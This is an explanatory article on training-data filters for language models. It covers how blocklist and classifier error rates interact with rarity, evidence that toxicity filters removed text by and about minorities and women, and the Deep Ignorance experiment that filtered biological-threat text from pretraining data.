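# What identity-content overfiltering predicts for filters that remove hazardous knowledge from training data

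## How training-data filters work and how their errors are counted

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents called the pretraining corpus. Most of the corpus comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the archive held around 250 billion pages in late 2023, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month.

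Before training, developers run the archive through filters, which are rules or programs that drop unwanted documents. Most of what these filters drop has nothing to do with safety. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes filtering 252.6 billion web documents down to 38.7 billion, a cut of 84.9%. Crude checks for pages that were too short, too long or full of repetition accounted for most of that cut.

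Two kinds of filter concern safety. A toxicity filter removes text that its makers judge offensive, hateful or sexual, so that the model produces less of it. A hazard filter removes text that its makers judge useful for building weapons, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones, or for mounting attacks, mainly cyberattacks. The reasoning is that a model cannot pass on what it never learned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering training data as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality as difficulties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends the approach for limiting dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses), but warns that experiments with it are expensive and error-prone.

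Toxicity filters came into use before hazard filters, and researchers later found that these filters had also removed legitimate text by and about minorities. Researchers don't yet know whether hazard filters similarly remove legitimate writing on biology, chemistry and computer security.

### Blocklists and classifiers

Albalak and colleagues break every method of data selection into a function that gives each document a number and a rule that turns the number into a decision. Safety filters mostly do this with a blocklist, a classifier, or both. (Some developers also exclude whole websites by address, a method that *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) lists beside the other two.)

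A blocklist is a list of terms whose presence marks a document for removal or further review. The best-studied case is C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single word from a public list of obscene terms was enough to remove a whole document. Blocklists take very little computation because the computer only looks up strings. They also ignore context, so a sex-education page and a pornographic one can match the same term. A developer can make the rule less strict by requiring more matches. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) required two terms before their biology blocklist flagged a document.

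A classifier is a model, usually a small one, trained on labelled examples to score how likely a document is to be unwanted. The developer chooses a classifier threshold and removes documents that score above it. Lowering the threshold removes more unwanted text but also more of the other text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, scored documents for harmfulness this way in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* and adjusted the threshold to trade safety against usefulness. The classifier itself does not determine the right threshold. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) notes that the documentation for Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier with scores from 0 to 1, recommends thresholds anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9.

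Developers can also chain the two tools, using the blocklist to flag suspicious documents and the classifier to check them. They run safety filters alongside filters for quality and duplicates, and the removals can add up. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the quality, content and deduplication filters used to build its corpus removed largely different documents, so together they removed far more than any one of them did.

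### Counting the errors

A filter's target text is the text it is meant to remove. Adjacent text is legitimate text that shares vocabulary or subject with the target. For example, a news report on hate speech is adjacent to hate speech, and a paper on vaccines may be adjacent to text that would help someone make a biological weapon. Collateral removal is the removal of any text the filter was not meant to remove. The discard set is everything the filter removed, rightly or wrongly.

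An invented example shows how the errors add up. Take a corpus of 400 million documents, about the size that EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the biology experiment, gives for its own filtering run. Suppose that 0.1% of the documents are target text. That makes 400,000 target documents and 399.6 million others. Now run a filter that catches 98% of target documents and wrongly removes 5% of the rest:

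- target documents removed: 0.98 × 400,000 = 392,000, with 8,000 slipping through;
- other documents removed: 0.05 × 399.6 million = 19.98 million.

The filter removes about 20.4 million documents, but only about 2% of them are target text. It removes 51 other documents for each one it was built to remove. The standard measures for this filter are as follows.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
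|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | true share of target text in the corpus | 0.1% |
| Removal rate | share of the corpus, or of one kind of text in it, that the filter removes | 5.1% |
| Recall | share of target text that the filter removes | 98% |
| False positive rate | share of non-target documents that the filter removes | 5% |
| Precision | share of removed documents that were target text | 1.9% |

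Nothing is wrong with the classifier here; by ordinary standards 98% and 5% are good figures. The trouble comes from rarity. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general relation:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

When prevalence is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Holding recall at 98% and the false positive rate at 5%, and changing only how common the target text is, gives this:

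| Prevalence | Target documents removed | Other documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 392,000 | 19.98 million | 1.9% |
| 1% | 3.92 million | 19.8 million | 16.5% |
| 10% | 39.2 million | 18 million | 68.5% |
| 50% | 196 million | 10 million | 95.1% |

The bottom row matters in practice because developers often test a classifier on a set with a far higher share of target text than the web has. A filter that is 95% precise on an evenly split test set can be 2% precise on the corpus. Computer security researchers have long known about this problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces it to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, where real attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber them even when the false-alarm rate is low. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision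 and recall as measures for rare events, but cautions that both can mislead if the test data inflate the share of the rare class.

Precision in the invented corpus would reach 50% only if the false positive rate fell from 5% to about 0.1%. A second stage helps because target text is less rare in the documents it reviews. If a second classifier with the same error rates reviewed the 20.4 million discarded documents and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 1 million documents would still be wrongly removed, precision would rise to 28%, and recall would fall to 96%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because two classifiers that respond to the same vocabulary will tend to err on the same documents.

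These definitions imply that precision equals recall times prevalence divided by the removal rate. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so if 0.1% of a corpus is target text, a filter that removes 5% of the corpus can have a precision of at most 2%. An outsider who knows the removal rate and has a rough idea of the prevalence can therefore estimate the maximum precision without seeing the discarded documents.

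Low precision may still be a deliberate choice. According to *DETER* (2026), a missed document stays in training, while a false positive removes useful neighbouring text. A developer who is more worried about missed documents will accept many false positives. O'Brien and colleagues say they erred on the side of removing too much.

Filters respond to words and subjects, so their false positives are concentrated in text adjacent to what they target. A low overall false positive rate can therefore coincide with heavy losses in that text. Suppose that 10% of the invented corpus, or 40 million documents, is adjacent, and that all the false positives come from there. With an overall false positive rate of 5%, the filter removes half of the legitimate text on the subject. The 10% figure is plausible, at least for toxicity filters. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) separates toxic text from "topical"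 text, which discusses harmful subjects without being harmful, and finds that topical text makes up 3.44% of Common Crawl, 6.81% of C4 and 10.63% of FineWeb, another web corpus.

All of these measures require knowing which documents are target text, and nobody knows this for a real corpus. Longpre and colleagues state that they "do not have ground truth" and use "toxic" only for whatever triggers the classifier. Different classifiers also flag different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran three toxicity classifiers over the same web sentences. One flagged 459 and another 2,649, and the third flagged only 35.8% of those 2,649. People can identify target text by reading, but estimating recall takes much more reading than estimating precision. Precision requires only a random sample of the discard set, while recall also requires finding the target documents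 that the filter missed, which in the invented example are 8,000 among 380 million.

### Text removed and ability lost

Even if a filter removes 20 million legitimate documents, the model may not be worse at anything. Examining the discarded documents shows how much legitimate text the filter removed. The direct way to measure how much legitimate ability the model lost is to train one model with the filter and one without, then test both. The evidence on filters often conflates lost text with lost ability.

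Longpre and colleagues measured both at once. They used Perspective API to filter a version of C4 made without its blocklist, at five thresholds, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each result. They then compared each model's answers to questions in several fields with those of a model trained on the full corpus.

| Toxicity threshold | Share of C4 kept | Change in average score | Change in biomedical score |
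|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −2.5 |

The average falls as the filter tightens, though Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller corpus may explain some of the loss. In the biomedical column, however, most of the damage occurs by the time the filter has removed 5% of the text, and removing another 34% adds nothing to it. Each row describes only one trained model, so any single cell is weak evidence. Still, removal rate is clearly a poor guide to lost ability, and the same team's experiments with quality filters show this more strongly. Removing the 9% of C4 that a classifier rated lowest in quality raised the average score by 2.5, and a model trained on only 46% of the corpus still beat the one trained on all of it.

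The subject matter of removed text doesn't reliably predict what a model will lose, either. In the Pile, a corpus built from 22 sources, removing the academic sources (13% of the text) slightly raised scores on academic questions, while removing the Common Crawl portion (27%) lowered them by 5.9. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the model could learn academic material elsewhere because ordinary web pages cover much of it too. But removing PubMed, the biomedical literature, lowered biomedical scores by 5.8. Whether a model can do without a body of legitimate text seems to depend on whether the rest of the corpus covers the same material.

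The questions also differ in how much computation they take to answer. Albalak and colleagues estimate that training a model of 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) takes about five days on eight high-end processors, and a fair comparison needs at least two such runs. Reading a few thousand discarded documents requires no training. Yet published work on hazard filters has leaned toward testing what the trained models can do. Chen and colleagues, for instance, report no significant drop on standard benchmarks but give no removal rate. By contrast, Dodge and colleagues examined the text excluded from C4 but trained no new models to measure the effect of removing it.

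### The argument from precedent

The case for suspecting hazard filters of collateral removal rests on what happened with toxicity filters. In numbered form it runs:

1. Toxicity filters removed adjacent text along with their target text, including identity content, meaning text by or about a social group such as LGBTQ people or speakers of African American English.
2. Nobody measured this at the time. Developers had already trained large models on C4 when Dodge and colleagues examined what its blocklist had excluded.
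3. Hazard filters use the same tools, namely blocklists and classifiers with thresholds.
4. Therefore developers and outside researchers should expect similar losses from hazard filters, and should look for them.

The conclusion includes a prediction and a recommendation, both based on the similarity between filters for identity content and filters for hazardous knowledge. The recommendation also depends on timing, because once a developer has trained a model on a corpus, correcting filtering errors means training again. The argument covers only the loss of text. Concluding that models will also be worse at legitimate biology or security work requires assuming that the rest of the corpus doesn't make up for what the filter removed.

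## What toxicity filters removed, and how it was discovered

Shutterstock, a stock-photo website, created the blocklist that was later used to filter C4. The company uses this public file, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, to keep awkward words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. In the file's introduction, the company acknowledges that inclusion is subjective and gives its test for a word: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The test is sensible for search suggestions, because a user who isn't offered "sex" as a completion can still type the word.

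Shutterstock had used the list only to avoid suggesting certain words. When Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google built C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, they dropped every page that contained any listed word, to remove offensive language. They also dropped lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, placeholder text, and pages that a language detector did not rate as English with at least 99% probability. C4 became training data for T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of the time.

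Dodge and colleagues measured the effect in 2021 by comparing versions of the corpus with and without the blocklist.

| Version of the corpus | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages from the snapshot, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters, including the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist therefore removed 30 million documents, or 7.6% of those that had survived the other filters.

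### Inside the discard set

To find out what those documents were about, Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 and used a standard algorithm to group them into 50 clusters by how often they used each word, with extra weight for words that are rare elsewhere. Sixteen clusters, holding 31% of the sample, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

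The remaining 69% included some clusters of hate speech. Clusters also reflect the typical vocabulary of their documents, so a sex-education page can land in a sexual cluster and an abusive rant about a senator in a political one. Still, the clustering shows that the blocklist removed text on many subjects that its users did not want to remove.

Dodge and colleagues then looked for identity content, using 22 search patterns for words that refer to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each pattern they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the word and removal:

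PMI = log [ P(word and removal) ÷ (P(word) × P(removal)) ]

A value of zero means that the blocklist removed pages with the word at the same rate as pages in general, and a higher value means that it removed them more often. Words for sexual orientation had the highest values, well above those for race and ethnicity. They included "heterosexual" as well as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", which suggests that the blocklist removed discussion of sexuality in general. The effect still falls mainly on gay and lesbian people, because pages about heterosexual people, such as a page about a wedding, seldom use the word "heterosexual".

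The researchers also read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay". They classified 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones as non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

To study text by minorities, rather than about them, Dodge and colleagues needed to know who had written each page. They considered guessing this neither feasible nor ethical, so they estimated each page's dialect instead. They assigned each page its most likely dialect using an existing statistical model built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity.

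| Most likely dialect | Removal rate | Share of C4 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Reclaimed slurs may be part of the explanation. Dodge and colleagues cite research finding that one such word on the list is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. A blocklist cannot distinguish between speakers.

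The high removal rate for African American English in the table applies to a small number of documents. If 0.07% of the 365 million surviving documents were in African American English, that is about 256,000, and a removal rate of 42% implies about 440,000 before filtering. The blocklist therefore removed roughly 185,000, which is 0.6% of the discard set. These counts are approximate, because the four dialect rates, weighted by size, imply an overall removal rate of about 6.3%, while the document totals give 7.6%. A random sample of 1,000 discarded documents would contain about six in African American English, so someone reading it might easily conclude that the filter had no particular effect on the dialect. To detect the loss, an auditor has to measure the share of the group's own text that was removed.

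### How much weight these figures can bear

The 42% is a removal rate, not a false positive rate. Some of the removed documents in African American English were presumably pornographic or hateful, as in every dialect, and Dodge and colleagues did not report reading them to find out how many. If the model's African American category contained a larger share of pornography than its White-aligned category, a perfectly accurate filter would also have removed a larger share of its documents.

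The dialect model may also be less reliable on web pages because it was trained on tweets, which are shorter and more informal than most web pages. It also relies on vocabulary, so profanity that was common in one group's tweets could lead it to assign a web page to that group's dialect. The same word might then cause both the dialect label and the removal, and part of the gap between 42% and 6.2% would come from the method. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Hispanic-aligned English shows a similar one, but nobody can tell from the published figures how much it explains.

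The hand-read sample avoids both problems because people judged the documents themselves, but it is tiny. The percentages would fit 50 documents for each word, with 11 for "lesbian" and 18 for "gay" that were neither sexual nor offensive. If so, the 95% confidence intervals for those shares are 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay". Most of the removed documents in both groups, 78% and 64%, were sexual or offensive. These two figures estimate the filter's precision, as the previous section used the term, and they are much higher than the claim that the filter erased gay and lesbian people from the corpus would suggest. However, they cover only the removed documents. Measuring how much legitimate writing on gay and lesbian subjects was lost would also require knowing how much survived.

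The C4 study shows that filtering removed text it was not meant to remove, and that this affected some groups more than others. The exact amounts are uncertain.

### A penalty on length

Because one listed word was enough to remove a page, longer pages were at greater risk. Suppose that each token has a small chance *p* of being a listed word, independently of the tokens around it. A document of *L* tokens survives only if all of them are clean, so

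chance of at least one match = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

The table shows the chances if one token in 10,000 is a listed word. The right-hand column gives them for a rule that requires two matches, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used for their biology blocklist.

| Length of document | Removed after one match | Removed after two matches |
|---|---|---|
| 430 tokens | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1,400 tokens | 13% | 0.9% |
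| 10,000 tokens | 63% | 26% |

All three documents are equally clean per page, but the longest has more chances to match. Requiring a second match before removing a document keeps many more documents of every length, but it keeps proportionally more of the short ones, so the bias against long documents grows.

The published totals for C4 fit this pattern. The blocklist removed 42 billion tokens in 30 million documents, or about 1,400 tokens per document, while the documents that stayed averaged about 430. Rounding in the totals could shift the 1,400 figure by about 80 either way, but the removed documents would still be more than three times as long on average. The blocklist therefore removed 21% of the text by removing 7.6% of the documents.

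Chance matches may not be the only reason the removed documents were longer. Pornographic stories could be longer than the average web page, in which case the gap would partly reflect the text the blocklist was meant to remove. But a rough calculation shows that chance could be enough to explain the gap. When *p* is small, a document's risk of removal is nearly proportional to its length, so the average length of the removed documents should be the overall average multiplied by 1 + *c*², where *c* is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. The overall average before the blocklist was about 500 tokens, so *c* has to be about 1.3 to give an average of 1,400. Web pages could well vary that much, since most are short and a few are enormous, but the totals don't include the spread of lengths, so they can't be used to check this. Listed words also tend to cluster in the same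 documents, which makes removal rise more slowly with length than the formula implies.

Length matters for the texts a developer would most like to keep. Legal judgments, medical reviews and novels are long, and all have reason to use the word "sex". Dodge and colleagues did not adjust their dialect figures for length either, so some of the differences in removal between dialect categories may be due to document length.

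### Why outsiders could check

The discovery was possible because C4 was unusually open. Google's researchers had published the scripts that built it, the snapshot came from a public archive, and the word list was on the web. Anyone could run the scripts without the blocklist step and compare the result with C4 to see what the blocklist had removed, but a run cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Allen Institute for AI or the University of Washington, paid for it so that others didn't have to. They put all three versions online, with a searchable index and a forum for reporting problems.

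This gave them the discarded text, so they could directly examine what was missing instead of inferring it from a finished model's behavior. They could also return to the text with new questions, first about subjects, then about identity terms and dialects. They recommended that builders of web corpora stop using blocklists and describe what they exclude as well as what they include. Developers have since tended to publish less about their filters.

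The blocklist had a small effect on the vocabulary of T5, which Google had trained on C4 before the audit. Its developers derived the vocabulary from the filtered corpus, which contained none of the listed words. T5 therefore has no token for "sex" and represents the word as "s" and "ex".

Dodge and colleagues also predicted that a model trained on such a corpus would work poorly on text from and about minorities, but they didn't train any models to check. Two teams ran related experiments the same year, both using classifiers.

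### Classifiers in place of word lists

A classifier can in principle keep a medical article and remove a pornographic one. Longpre and colleagues describe Perspective API as far more accurate than word lists and other simple rules. They add that it labels some neutral text as toxic and reflects the values of the people who annotated its training data.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues studied those annotations in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They took GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and applied four methods for making its output less toxic. One trained the model further on inoffensive comments, two steered its word choice during generation, and one generated ten passages and returned the least toxic. All four relied on a collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not.

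The test measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Xu and colleagues used inoffensive tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, which kept the content roughly constant while changing the dialect. They also collected 1,000 inoffensive tweets containing identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim". One of the steering methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the identity tweets. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on African American English than on White-aligned English before steering, and almost 400 times higher at another method's strongest setting.

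Xu and colleagues trace the disparity to the labels and give two reasons. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words for those minorities appear disproportionately in comments that annotators correctly label as toxic. A classifier trained on the comments learns both associations. The second is harder to remedy because it would arise even if every annotator were careful and informed.

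The paper is good evidence about toxicity labels but only indirect evidence about filtering. None of the four methods filtered a pretraining corpus, and steering at full strength is a much blunter intervention than any filter a developer would use.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested this directly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, removed those above a threshold, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. They did this for three thresholds and compared the results with a model trained on C4 as released. In the table, loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of inoffensive prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic.

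| Perspective threshold | Share of C4 kept | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 17% |

Removing the first 15% of the documents achieved more than half of the total reduction in toxic output and barely hurt performance on inoffensive text. The strictest filter discarded 78% of the corpus and left a model whose overall loss roughly matched that of a model a third of its size trained on the whole corpus. Checking the unfiltered model's output with a separate classifier worked far better than any of these filters, lowering the figure in the last column to 5%.

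Filtering harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model did equally well for men and women (losses of 3.412 and 3.414), but the filtered model did worse for women than for men. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about any other ethnic group tested, and filtering raised the loss on these sentences most. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. Each comparison uses the same pair of models on different texts, so the smaller training corpus can't by itself explain why loss rose more for some groups than for others. Welbl and colleagues started from C4 as released, so these effects were in addition to those of the blocklist already applied to it.

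They also compared Perspective API's scores with human judgments. Most passages from the strongly filtered models that scored above 0.75 for toxicity were false positives, as one would expect once real toxicity had become rare. The mistakes also had a pattern. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the passages from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5. When the researchers prompted that model with tweets, Perspective API flagged toxic continuations for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters, who judged 100 passages for each setting, saw no clear difference.

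Loss can miss this kind of harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter checks a model's output and lets through at least a fraction ε of it, the loss per token on a document of *n* tokens can't rise by more than −(ln ε) ÷ *n*. For a filter that passes a quarter of the output and a document of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.014, which is smaller than most of the differences in the table above. Such a filter could block every sentence about female actors and barely raise the loss. The bound applies to filters on output, but Welbl and colleagues warn that similar problems affect training filters. Although a large gap in loss between groups is a sign of bias, a filter can be biased without producing one.

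Better classifiers may have reduced these errors since 2021. *Dolma*, for instance, tested its toxicity classifier on several English dialects, which few others have done. But the underlying difficulty remained in 2024. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes a test in which five language models judged uses of LGBTQ+ slurs that gender-queer annotators had labelled non-derogatory. In some cases the models were right less than 24% of the time. These models were tested as content moderators. A pretraining filter has to process hundreds of millions of documents, so it usually relies on a smaller model that takes less compute to run.

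### What a threshold leaves unsaid

The thresholds of 0.2 and below did not remove far more text than the 0.3 to 0.9 that the Perspective API documentation recommends, although lower thresholds should be stricter. Using the same classifier on the same web snapshot, Longpre and colleagues removed 39% of documents at 0.3, while Welbl and colleagues removed 15% at 0.2.

The blocklist, which Longpre and colleagues had left out, accounts for less than 8% of the documents. The rest of the difference presumably comes from how the two teams prepared and scored the text. For example, the amount removed depends a lot on whether a long page gets one overall score or the score of its worst passage. A developer who discloses only a classifier and a threshold therefore tells outsiders little about how much was removed, so they need the removal rate as well.

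Toxicity filtering also made models worse at recognising toxic text, a problem unrelated to identity. Some models are used for this task, mainly in content moderation. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering the pretraining corpus made models less likely to produce toxic text but worse at identifying it in three collections of hateful or offensive language. The deficit persisted even though every model was further trained on labelled examples of the task before the test. Welbl and colleagues saw a similar effect on a smaller scale. A toxicity classifier built on their unfiltered model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for one built on their most filtered model. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed the least toxic documents, they found benefits for particular tasks.

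This loss came from removing the text the filter targeted, so a more precise filter would not have prevented it. Even a filter that removed every hateful document and nothing else would leave a model with fewer examples of hatred to learn from.

### Seven filters on the same text

The studies described so far each examined one filter or classifier. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on the same material. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, identified the people named in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Their "post-colonial" category, which they contrast with "Western", includes minorities within Western countries, such as African Americans. The figures are the percentage of mentions each filter removed.

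| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| fastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
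| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically remove more mentions of women than of men. The gap is large for three of the five filters. The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women at almost twice the rate for Western men, and profanity-check at about four times the rate. Perspective API shows hardly any gap. Each sample contains about 22,000 mentions of Western women, so the difference between removal rates of 0.13% and 0.11% comes to four or five mentions. HateBase, a hate-speech list, removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. The results show no consistent pattern by origin, and the Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western people of both sexes at higher rates than mentions of post-colonial people.

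It is also unclear how much of the gap between men and women is collateral removal. The most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, which is not among their five most common occupations in the unfiltered samples. The filters may have been meant to remove many of those sentences, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing them isn't necessarily bad. But some matches were plainly absurd, such as "married to", which was among the five most frequent matches for HateBase. The top five for the Shutterstock list included "dick", which is also a man's first name, so the list may have removed some men only because of their name.

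The percentages are not comparable with those for C4. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists and classifiers to single sentences, whereas C4's builders deleted a whole page if it contained one listed word, so the same list would remove much more under the C4 rule. The benchmark also covers only people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, where Western men are heavily represented. It does not measure the filters' effects on dialect or on pages that mention gay and lesbian people without naming anyone, so it does not test the largest effects that Dodge and colleagues found.

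The last two rows of the table show quality filters, which keep text that resembles a reference collection and remove the rest. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one on Wikipedia articles and one on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. These filters removed 11% to 45% of mentions, while no toxicity filter removed more than 4.2%. The OpenWebText filter removed a third of all mentions of Western women, about eight times as many as the Shutterstock list did. Comparing only the rates for men and women would make the quality filters look harmless to women, because they removed mentions of men at even higher rates.

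The quality filters were poor at removing toxic text. The OpenWebText filter kept 69% of the sentences that one of the toxicity filters had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences. The Wikipedia filter kept about 90% of the flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences. Longpre and colleagues found that documents in C4 and the Pile with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low ones. Books ranked high on both toxicity and quality.

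## The Deep Ignorance experiment: filtering biological-threat text

Researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, led by O'Brien, built the hazard filter in 2025. They documented it in unusual detail, publishing their code, their trained models and a long account of their choices. They revised the paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

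Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which can remove safeguards that the developer added after pretraining. Deep Ignorance therefore tested whether a model that had never been trained on the hazardous text would be harder to turn to harmful use.

Testing this on real weapons knowledge would have been dangerous, so O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Its makers designed the questions to be harmless but related to dangerous knowledge. The biology part comes with 24,453 PubMed papers on the subjects of the questions and 66,360 on biology in general. O'Brien and colleagues used the first collection as their examples of target text.

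The target text in this experiment was therefore published science, used as a stand-in for text like weapons manuals. The documents counted as false positives below resembled neither.

### From papers to a blocklist

The team used Llama 3.3, a language model made by Meta, to search 15,231 of the target papers for scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary writing. They then asked the same model whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk.

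They say they then kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers were in target papers, so up to 60% could be in general biology papers. The general papers outnumbered the target papers by more than three to one, so a term could qualify by being between two and three times as common in the target papers. The team chose 40% by testing several values on labelled documents.

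The final list had 6,178 terms. A published random sample of 100 includes many names of viruses and laboratory materials, but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly", "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells). Two listed terms were enough to flag a document, and a review article on blood disorders could easily contain both "hematopoiesis" and "bioinformatics".

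The blocklist flagged about 34.5 million (8.42%) of the 410 million web documents in the pretraining corpus. It also flagged 9.36% of the 89 million documents set aside for annealing, a short late stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality text. Half of the annealing text came from the web, and the rest was mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and worked examples of questions and tasks.

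### The classifier and its threshold

The second stage was a classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team trained further on 198,184 labelled documents. Their initial labelled text was almost all scientific papers, and they worried that a classifier trained on it would miss the same knowledge in other forms. They therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged and Llama had labelled. They instructed Llama to label borderline documents as target text and to favour that label for technical text about COVID.

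The classifier gave each document a score between 0 and 1, and O'Brien and colleagues removed documents that scored above 0.0105. They report that they settled on this threshold, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents, and did little further tuning. They did not derive it from the relative harm of missed and wrongly removed documents, but if the scores were accurate probabilities, it would suit someone who thought that missing a target document was about 94 times as bad as removing a non-target one.

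Deep Ignorance also reports a model trained with the threshold at 0.5, which removed 2.02% of the annealing documents. The lower threshold removed 4.96%. About 59% of the documents removed at the lower threshold therefore scored below 0.5, so the classifier rated them as more likely to be harmless than not.

The classifier scored long documents in pieces, and one piece above the threshold was enough to remove the whole document. Both stages therefore made long documents more likely to be removed, as the C4 blocklist did. The published removal rates count documents, so the share of text lost may be higher.

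The team combined the two stages into a strong filter and a weak filter.

| Stage of training | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 500 billion tokens | Blocklist alone, 8.42% removed | Blocklist alone, 8.42% removed |
| Annealing, 50 billion tokens | Blocklist alone, 9.36% removed | Blocklist, then classifier, 4.96% removed |

The name "weak filter" is a little misleading, because it removed as much as the strong filter from the first ten-elevenths of the training text. The classifier affected what was removed only during annealing, the last eleventh.

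### The benefits

O'Brien and colleagues trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on unfiltered text and several others on text filtered in different ways, keeping everything else the same. They repeated some of the filtered text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

Models can score above chance on WMDP without the knowledge it is meant to test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, and three language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. The team dropped those questions from the multiple-choice test. They also made a second test, where guessing would again score 25%, that shows the model no options and compares the probabilities it assigns to each answer.

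The table also gives scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading. All figures are percentages. In the last row, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents in both stages of training.

| Model | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, no options shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
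| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
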